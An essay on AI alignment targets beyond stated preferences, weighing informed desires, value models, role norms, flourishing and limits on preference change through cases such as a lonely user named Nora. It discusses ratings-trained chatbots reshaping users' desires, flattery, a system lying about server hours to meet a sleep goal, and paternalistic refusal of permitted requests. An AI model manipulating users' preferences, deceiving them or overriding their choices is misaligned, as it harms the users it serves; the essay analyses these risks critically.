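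Her account could be wrong. Beacock and colleagues stress that people can feel more able without gaining skills or getting better results, and some participants worried about this. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The study was small, Google funded it, and it included only daily users, so it favoured enthusiasts over people who had tried a chatbot and given up. It can't show that AI usually makes people more capable, but it does show that we can't infer that someone is getting less of what she wants just because she delegates a lot.

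We also can't infer from her coming back that she is getting more of it, since the students used TikTok while wishing it were gone.

### Changing what people want

All this assumes that users' desires stay the same while the system tries to satisfy them, but a system can also raise its ratings by changing those desires.

Suppose a man asks an assistant each week for something to read, and rates each recommendation out of 10. He wants demanding history books, but ones he likes are hard to find, so his ratings for history average 5. If the assistant recommends thrillers instead, he is annoyed for three weeks and rates them 3. Then he gets a taste for them, and since there are plenty he would enjoy, he rates them 9 from then on.

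| What the assistant recommends | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 × 5 = 15 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 50 |
| Thrillers | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 × 9 = 63 | 72 |

If developers train the assistant to get the highest total rating over ten weeks, the training will favour thrillers, because recommending them earned higher totals with people like the man. This can change his taste even if nobody intends it and the assistant has no plan to do so. If the training counted only the current week's rating, it would favour history, which would score 5 against 3 for thrillers. The problem therefore becomes more serious when developers try to account for later ratings.

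Some evidence suggests that chatbots affect what people want from each other. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot twelve times over three weeks. Participants were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those given a flattering chatbot than among those given a neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

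These are small effects, and they may not be changes in intrinsic desires. Someone who finds a chatbot easy to talk to has learned of a new way to get something she already wanted. The researchers also hadn't trained the chatbot to change anyone's preferences. The study shows that a few weeks of flattery can shift where people would like to turn for advice, which is a reason to take the example of the thrillers seriously. But nobody has shown that training on ratings has produced a system that changes people's tastes in order to please them.

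The example of the thriller reader raises a problem for desire theories, whereas the other evidence shows faults in ratings. If developers knew exactly what people wanted, how strongly, and whether they got it, they could ignore the hired rater's guidelines, see that one man needs to make up with his sister, and discover that nobody is watching the man who suspects his neighbours. But the same knowledge about the reader would only confirm that he now loves thrillers and has plenty of them. If his ratings match his desires, the simple theory implies that the assistant did him good.

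Many people will accept that about thrillers, but it is harder to accept about a lonely woman whose chatbot is such constant company that she stops wanting friends. Her contentment raises the same difficulty as adaptive preferences, and a desire theorist can give the same reply, that she might have been much better off with the friends she used to want. In her case, though, the company that supplies the chatbot also collects her ratings, which will go up when she gives up on other people and won't show the life she could have had with them.

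Developers could try to prevent this by judging a system only by the preferences people had before they used it. But then a chatbot that got a bored teenager interested in poetry would count as a failure, because she hadn't wanted any beforehand. Tan and colleagues note that avoiding manipulation requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing what people value, and that it isn't obvious how to do this. We can't tell them apart from the teenager's ratings, because she may give poetry the same 9 out of 10 that the man gives his thrillers.

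## What could AI be aligned with instead of stated preferences?

Suppose Nora has moved to a city where she knows nobody. At two in the morning she asks a chatbot to keep her company until dawn every night, and to stop suggesting that she go to sleep or ring a friend. If its developers had trained it only to get high ratings, it would probably agree, and she would probably give it a thumbs up. But she also wants to make friends and keep a job that starts at eight, and the late nights could prevent both.

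People form attachments to chatbots. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues report in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that people spent on average four times as long with AI companions on the platform Character.AI as with ChatGPT. Some users say a companion eased their loneliness, and there is some evidence that companions can help prevent suicide. Others describe a dependence that resembles an unhealthy relationship with a person. We therefore can't assume that Nora's request is bad for her.

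Researchers have proposed several alternatives to stated preferences as targets for AI systems. Under most of them, the chatbot could talk to Nora tonight, but they differ on what it should do about the other nights.

### What she would want if she knew more

The oldest of these proposals is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should act only where people's volitions largely agree, which is why he calls the target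 coherent.

Yudkowsky describes three things that make a volition hard to use. All three could arise with Nora.

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain her volition to her as she is now. She might readily agree that she is too tired to meet anyone. She might find it incomprehensible that, after thirty years of reflection, she would want to live alone on an island.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable her volition is. Whether she would want to stay in the city may depend on whom she happens to meet next month.
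- **Muddle** is inconsistency. She might resent the chatbot for staying up with her and also resent it for leaving.

A chatbot that followed Nora's volition over a short distance would tell her how the nights are affecting her, if it knew, and help her in the way she would then choose. As an account of what is good for Nora, this is an informed-desire theory. Humanity's volition covers more than each person's own good, because it includes what people would want for each other.

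Tan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target when someone changes her mind because she has learned something. Informed preferences don't help when her preferences change for some other reason. If Nora spends a year talking to the chatbot and loses interest in having friends, she may know exactly as much as a Nora who spent the year in a choir and loves company. In that case, we can't choose between their preferences by asking which Nora is better informed.

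It is also unclear what full information would include. The chatbot could vividly remind Nora of every evening she has enjoyed with friends, or of every friend who has let her down, and either reminder could be accurate. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences can't settle what counts as full information, so anyone who uses the idea needs an outside standard. If that standard is whatever would lead Nora to choose what is good for her, the account is circular, as it was with the adviser who wants only the advisee's wellbeing. Yudkowsky tries to avoid an outside standard by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated, but at two in the morning Nora may want the chatbot to consider only how she feels now.

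Yudkowsky's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes coherent extrapolated volition for an extremely advanced AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target.

### What lies behind the request

A chatbot could try to find out what Nora already cares about, instead of predicting what a wiser Nora would want. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which separate people's lasting values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. In one version, a value is something a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice, and that matters to her as more than a means to something else.

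The chatbot would therefore ask Nora what she hopes to get from the company. She might say she wants somebody to remember what she told them yesterday and to notice if she disappeared. That would suggest she wants friendship, which the chatbot could help her look for elsewhere too. If she said she can't stand the silence in the flat, a radio might be enough. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example of someone who says he is interested in "healthy living". If he cares about feeling lively and enjoying exercise, an assistant that only tries to improve his blood test results has misunderstood him.

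They think that written principles alone aren't enough. If developers tell a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't determine whether the chatbot should supply the answers, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to him.

Edelman and colleagues say they aren't imposing any vision of the good life. Their approach seems closest to a desire theory that counts only some desires, but Nora doesn't decide alone which ones count. They want the models to pick out values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and community. If Nora simply likes chatting at night, as other people like crosswords, the simple desire theory counts that in full, while a thick model might discount it as a passing taste.

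### How a good assistant behaves

Other proposals start with how the system should behave. Tan and colleagues think an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should take part in agreeing on them. A homework tutor could reasonably tell Nora that it isn't there to keep people company. For a general-purpose chatbot, they suggest the norms of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what Nora wants, and when her options are hard to compare, it helps her choose without pretending to know which is best. It gives her values more weight than a passing request, lets them develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

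Such an assistant would probably talk to Nora tonight, admit that it doesn't know whether doing so every night would be good for her, and ask about the job. Tan and colleagues don't rely on any one theory of wellbeing, since the norms are supposed to get their authority from agreement. But people trying to agree on the norms will have to discuss what helps users. A good secretary does more or less what her employer asks, while a good nurse objects if a patient asks for something harmful. To decide which of them a chatbot should resemble, we need some idea of what harms Nora and how far the chatbot should try to prevent it.

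Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, distrust agreement as a source of norms, because people with bad values may agree on bad norms. They propose fixed minimum standards instead. The system should aim to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. They describe this as aligning AI with our aspirations, because people want accuracy and honesty when they think about the AI they would like to deal with, even though they reward flattery in the moment. Beyond these standards, the proposal leaves plenty of room for different values.

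Staying up with Nora is neither dishonest nor illegal, so the floor allows it. But the chatbot couldn't tell her that three hours' sleep is plenty, or claim without grounds that it had missed her all day. Kazeev and Phan would judge its competence by how well its results serve the user's goal, not by ratings. If Nora wants to make friends, the chatbot succeeds if she has some a year later, but if she wants to get through the night, it succeeds by talking until dawn. This makes the proposal close to a desire theory, and it offers little help when the goal itself is in doubt.

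### What would be good for her

A chatbot could also aim directly at Nora's wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper compares a good system to doctors and lawyers, who are paid for their judgement but leave the final decision to their clients.

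On this approach, the chatbot would follow Nora's life over months. It might talk to her tonight, help her find a choir that meets on Thursdays, and ask on Friday how it went. Laukkonen and colleagues want to measure whether an AI system is a scaffold that helps users grow or a crutch that makes them dependent. It would be a good sign if Nora needed the chatbot less as she got to know people.

Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of flourishing combines pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods such as close relationships, and virtues such as courage. These often go together. The choir, for example, might give Nora all four. But if she enjoys the nights and wants them to continue while gradually losing the chance of friendship, her pleasure and desire are reasons to stay up, and the lost friendship is a reason not to. Combining the theories doesn't determine how the chatbot should weigh these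 reasons. Laukkonen and colleagues want systems to show people such trade-offs rather than settle them by maximising a single measure.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would ask what Nora is able to do rather than how well her life is going. Ruan defines the value of a system as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. This definition partly responds to the worry that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. The chatbot adds to Nora's capabilities if talking to it gives her the confidence to speak to her neighbours, and reduces them if it leaves her too tired to go out, even if she is delighted with it and pays for the premium version. A contented recluse who could easily make friends lacks nothing by this measure. But Ruan is proposing a way to value economic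 activity, and doesn't specify what a chatbot should say in a given conversation.

Others would align AI with needs. In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) call for "needs-aware" AI and, like Doyal and Gough, distinguish needs from their satisfiers. A needs-aware system would therefore not take Nora's request as proof that she needs the chatbot, since her sister or the choir might also meet her need for company. Human and Watkins admit that there is no agreement on what needs are and say they aren't proposing answers.

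Kirk and colleagues use the narrower idea of basic psychological needs to think about relationships between people and AI systems. In self-determination theory, these needs are autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that short-term changes in all three could help predict later wellbeing. A chatbot might track these changes by asking Nora each week whether she feels in charge of her life, capable and close to others.

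The last question is awkward, because Nora may feel close to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues argue that these relationships are significant mainly because users perceive themselves to be in one, whatever happens inside the AI system. Nora's answer could therefore stay high while she loses touch with everyone she knows. Researchers could ask only about closeness to people, but they would be assuming that human friends are better for her than the chatbot, which is an objective theorist's claim.

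### How her wants may change

The lonely user who stops wanting friends is the hardest case for any system that aims to satisfy its users. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, deal with it by limiting how a system may change people. The system would aim at its best estimate of Nora's true wellbeing, which they take to include both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of flourishing, so they assume a hybrid theory. But it would have to stay within five limits:

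1. It must not cause too much conflict between her momentary wants and her longer-term commitments.
2. When she looks back at the end, she must not regret too much of what happened.
3. It must not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
4. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The second limit won't protect Nora if she has lost interest in friends by the time she looks back, because she will have no regrets. The third limit is supposed to catch such cases by comparing how her preferences develop when she uses the system with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as a different chatbot.

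Suppose we could score how much she wants human company from 0 to 10. With an ordinary chatbot, her score would stay at 8 for four weeks. With an all-night companion, it would be 7, then 6, 5 and 4. The total influence is the sum of the weekly gaps:

|7 − 8| + |6 − 8| + |5 − 8| + |4 − 8| = 10

If developers limited the weekly gap to 3 and the total to 6, the companion would exceed both limits in the fourth week. A system that could predict this would have to avoid becoming that kind of companion from the start.

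The result depends heavily on the baseline. If Nora had used no chatbot, loneliness might have made her give up on people just as quickly, and her score would also have gone 7, 6, 5, 4. Measured against that baseline, the companion had no influence. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison varies, and in education it might be a human tutor. For Nora it might be a good friend, who would have encouraged her to see more people. But anyone who chooses the friend as the baseline has already decided how Nora's wants ought to develop.

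Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody has to make such judgements, and want developers to make them openly. They discuss an earlier rule intended to avoid these judgements. Under it, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Almost anything a chatbot did for Nora would seem worse than doing nothing to some possible future Nora, so the rule would often prevent it from acting.

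### What anyone has tried

Most of these proposals exist mainly on paper, though developers already use parts of some of them.

| Target | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | A proposal for a much more advanced AI |
| Norms for the system's role | Developers train chatbots on written principles and on judgements of how helpful an answer is |
| Thick models of value | Researchers have tried a way of collecting people's values; the rest is mostly theory |
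| Flourishing | A few early tests, mostly of answers to single questions |
| A floor of aspirations | Developers train and test for accuracy and honesty, but the complete floor is a proposal |
| Limits on changing preferences | A mathematical sketch that leaves the measures and limits open |
| Capabilities | An economic theory that its author deliberately left without equations |
| Needs | Calls for research |

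Edelman and colleagues describe an attempt to collect people's values using a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed Americans about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first said that the Bible forbids abortion might, on reflection, care about whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

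Researchers have also trained a model on principles that the public wrote. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited about a thousand Americans to draft a constitution for a chatbot. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the resulting model was less biased on several social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests of ability. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its principles where they differed from the public's views, but rejected some suggestions as too risky.

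These experiments suggest that people who disagree about a lot can still produce principles that many of them accept, and that developers can train chatbots on those principles. But the experiments didn't measure whether the resulting chatbots improved anyone's life. Even if most participants agreed that chatbots should encourage lonely people to go out, that could still be bad advice for Nora.

Developers' principles have moved somewhat beyond lists of forbidden answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out whose instructions the model should follow when OpenAI, the business that built an app and the app's user disagree. A December 2025 update added instructions about character, including to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, is about eighty pages long. Laukkonen and colleagues describe it as relying on ethical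 reasoning more than prohibitions, with genuine helpfulness and ethics as priorities alongside safety. They think future versions of such documents should specify which dimensions of wellbeing a model should support and how it should balance conflicting ideas of a good life. Without that guidance, a chatbot told to be warm could either talk with Nora until dawn or tell her to get some sleep.

Publishing principles for an AI also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *Claude's new constitution*, by Anthropic, describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes what Claude does, but warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

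### Who decides?

Each proposal requires someone to make a choice that affects Nora: which facts a better-informed Nora would have in mind, which role the chatbot plays, which parts of flourishing to measure, or which baseline to use. At present, a small group at an AI company often makes that choice. For example, Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic publishes, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, though many other people and several Claude models also contributed.

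Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, and leave the question open. They would like many groups to adapt AI systems to their own values, so that no single company's values reach everybody. This would help Nora if she agreed with the group that adapted her chatbot. But if that group were her church and she had quietly stopped believing, she might prefer the company's version.

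Their more promising suggestion is to let each user choose. Some people could use a system that simply follows instructions, and others could ask for one that holds them to their long-term goals. They call the second arrangement consented guidance. It doesn't avoid the problem of adaptive preferences, because what Nora consents to may reflect what she has learned to expect. But it lets her make the initial choice about her own life, and she can change her mind if the guidance is annoying or wrong.

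### When may the chatbot act against a clear wish?

A chatbot could go against Nora's wishes by arguing with her, declining to talk after midnight, or tricking her into going to bed. A reason that justifies one of these may not justify another.

Yudkowsky thinks an ordinary human helper should stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good. He makes an exception for a genie that could grant any wish. If the genie warned Fred that a wish was dangerous but granted it anyway, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and killing him.

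Nora's chatbot is more like the friend than the genie, because it knows only what she has told it and another late night is unlikely to kill her. The comparison would change if she threatened to harm herself. Yudkowsky also held that an AI acting on humanity's volition should need much stronger grounds to steer people towards something specific than to warn them off a mistake. By that standard, telling Nora that she may regret the late nights would be easier to justify than steering her into a choir.

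Kazeev and Phan give a strong argument against tricking Nora. A system that developers grade on results, such as how much sleep she gets, could learn to tell her falsely that its servers close at midnight, and the lie might work every night. But lying to her for her own good is much the same as flattering her to win her approval, so Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit on how the system may pursue good results, rather than one more thing to weigh against them. If honest advice doesn't work, the chatbot can try putting it differently, but it can't lie.

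The hardest cases are those in which Nora's own wishes conflict. Suppose on Sunday afternoon she asks the chatbot to end every conversation at midnight, even if she begs it not to. On Tuesday at two in the morning, she begs. Whatever the chatbot does, it will go against something she clearly asked for. Sunday's request seems to have some authority, since she made it calmly and with nights like this in mind. There are exceptions, for example if her father died a few hours earlier. But on an ordinary night, the chatbot can justify keeping to the limit by pointing to her own instruction, without claiming to know what makes a life go well.

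If Nora never made the request on Sunday, a developer that imposes the same limit needs another justification. The developer may decline to provide all-night companionship, just as a café may close at ten. But if it does so because it has decided that Nora ought to have human friends, it is acting on a view of her good that she may not share.

### The case for doing what she asks

The best argument for keeping stated preferences as the default is that Nora should usually have the final say, even when she is wrong about what is good for her.

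Nora knows things the chatbot doesn't. She may have already tried two choirs, or be waiting for her sister to move to the city in March. Even if the chatbot knew all this, Nora would still be the one who has to live her life. Yudkowsky lists letting Fred open the wrong box as one way to help him, because he would learn to choose more carefully. If a chatbot quietly arranged Nora's evenings, she would get less practice at arranging them herself.

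Even well-informed people disagree about what a good life is. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Confucian traditions that stress harmony and duties to others, Buddhist traditions that aim at freedom from craving, and existentialist traditions that hold people must create their own meaning. These could support different advice about solitude. Suppose a thousand people make Nora's request to a chatbot, and refusing would be good for 800 of them and bad for 200, including a nurse who has just finished a night shift and a man whose wife died last week. If the chatbot refuses everyone, it harms those 200. If it explains why refusing might be better and then does what they ask, it can keep the 200 company, and some of the other 800 may decide to go to bed.

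There is also good reason to distrust whoever would overrule Nora. A company that charges by the hour would be tempted to conclude that long conversations help people flourish, while one with high computing costs might decide that shorter ones are better. Tan and colleagues warn that an AI system intended to serve everyone's preferences could end up serving its creators' values. Governments may also want to influence these systems, and China legally requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values". Anyone who would trust a wise and kind developer to look after Nora has to consider which developers and governments would actually get that power.

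But distrust of developers is also a reason not to rely entirely on requests and ratings. A company can respect each of Nora's requests while designing a product that makes her increasingly likely to ask for another night. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary acting for thousands of customers could pay an AI company according to how much it had benefited those customers, judged by their own values. That would reduce the company's incentive to keep Nora talking, but it would also give the company a reason to influence how the intermediary measures benefit.

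The argument for deference therefore supports following what Nora says after an honest conversation, which is different from training a system to maximize thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot could tell her once that she may be losing sleep and friends because of the late nights, ask whether she would like a limit, and keep talking with her if she says no. Its developers could also stop rewarding it for how long she uses it, without making it refuse any of her requests.
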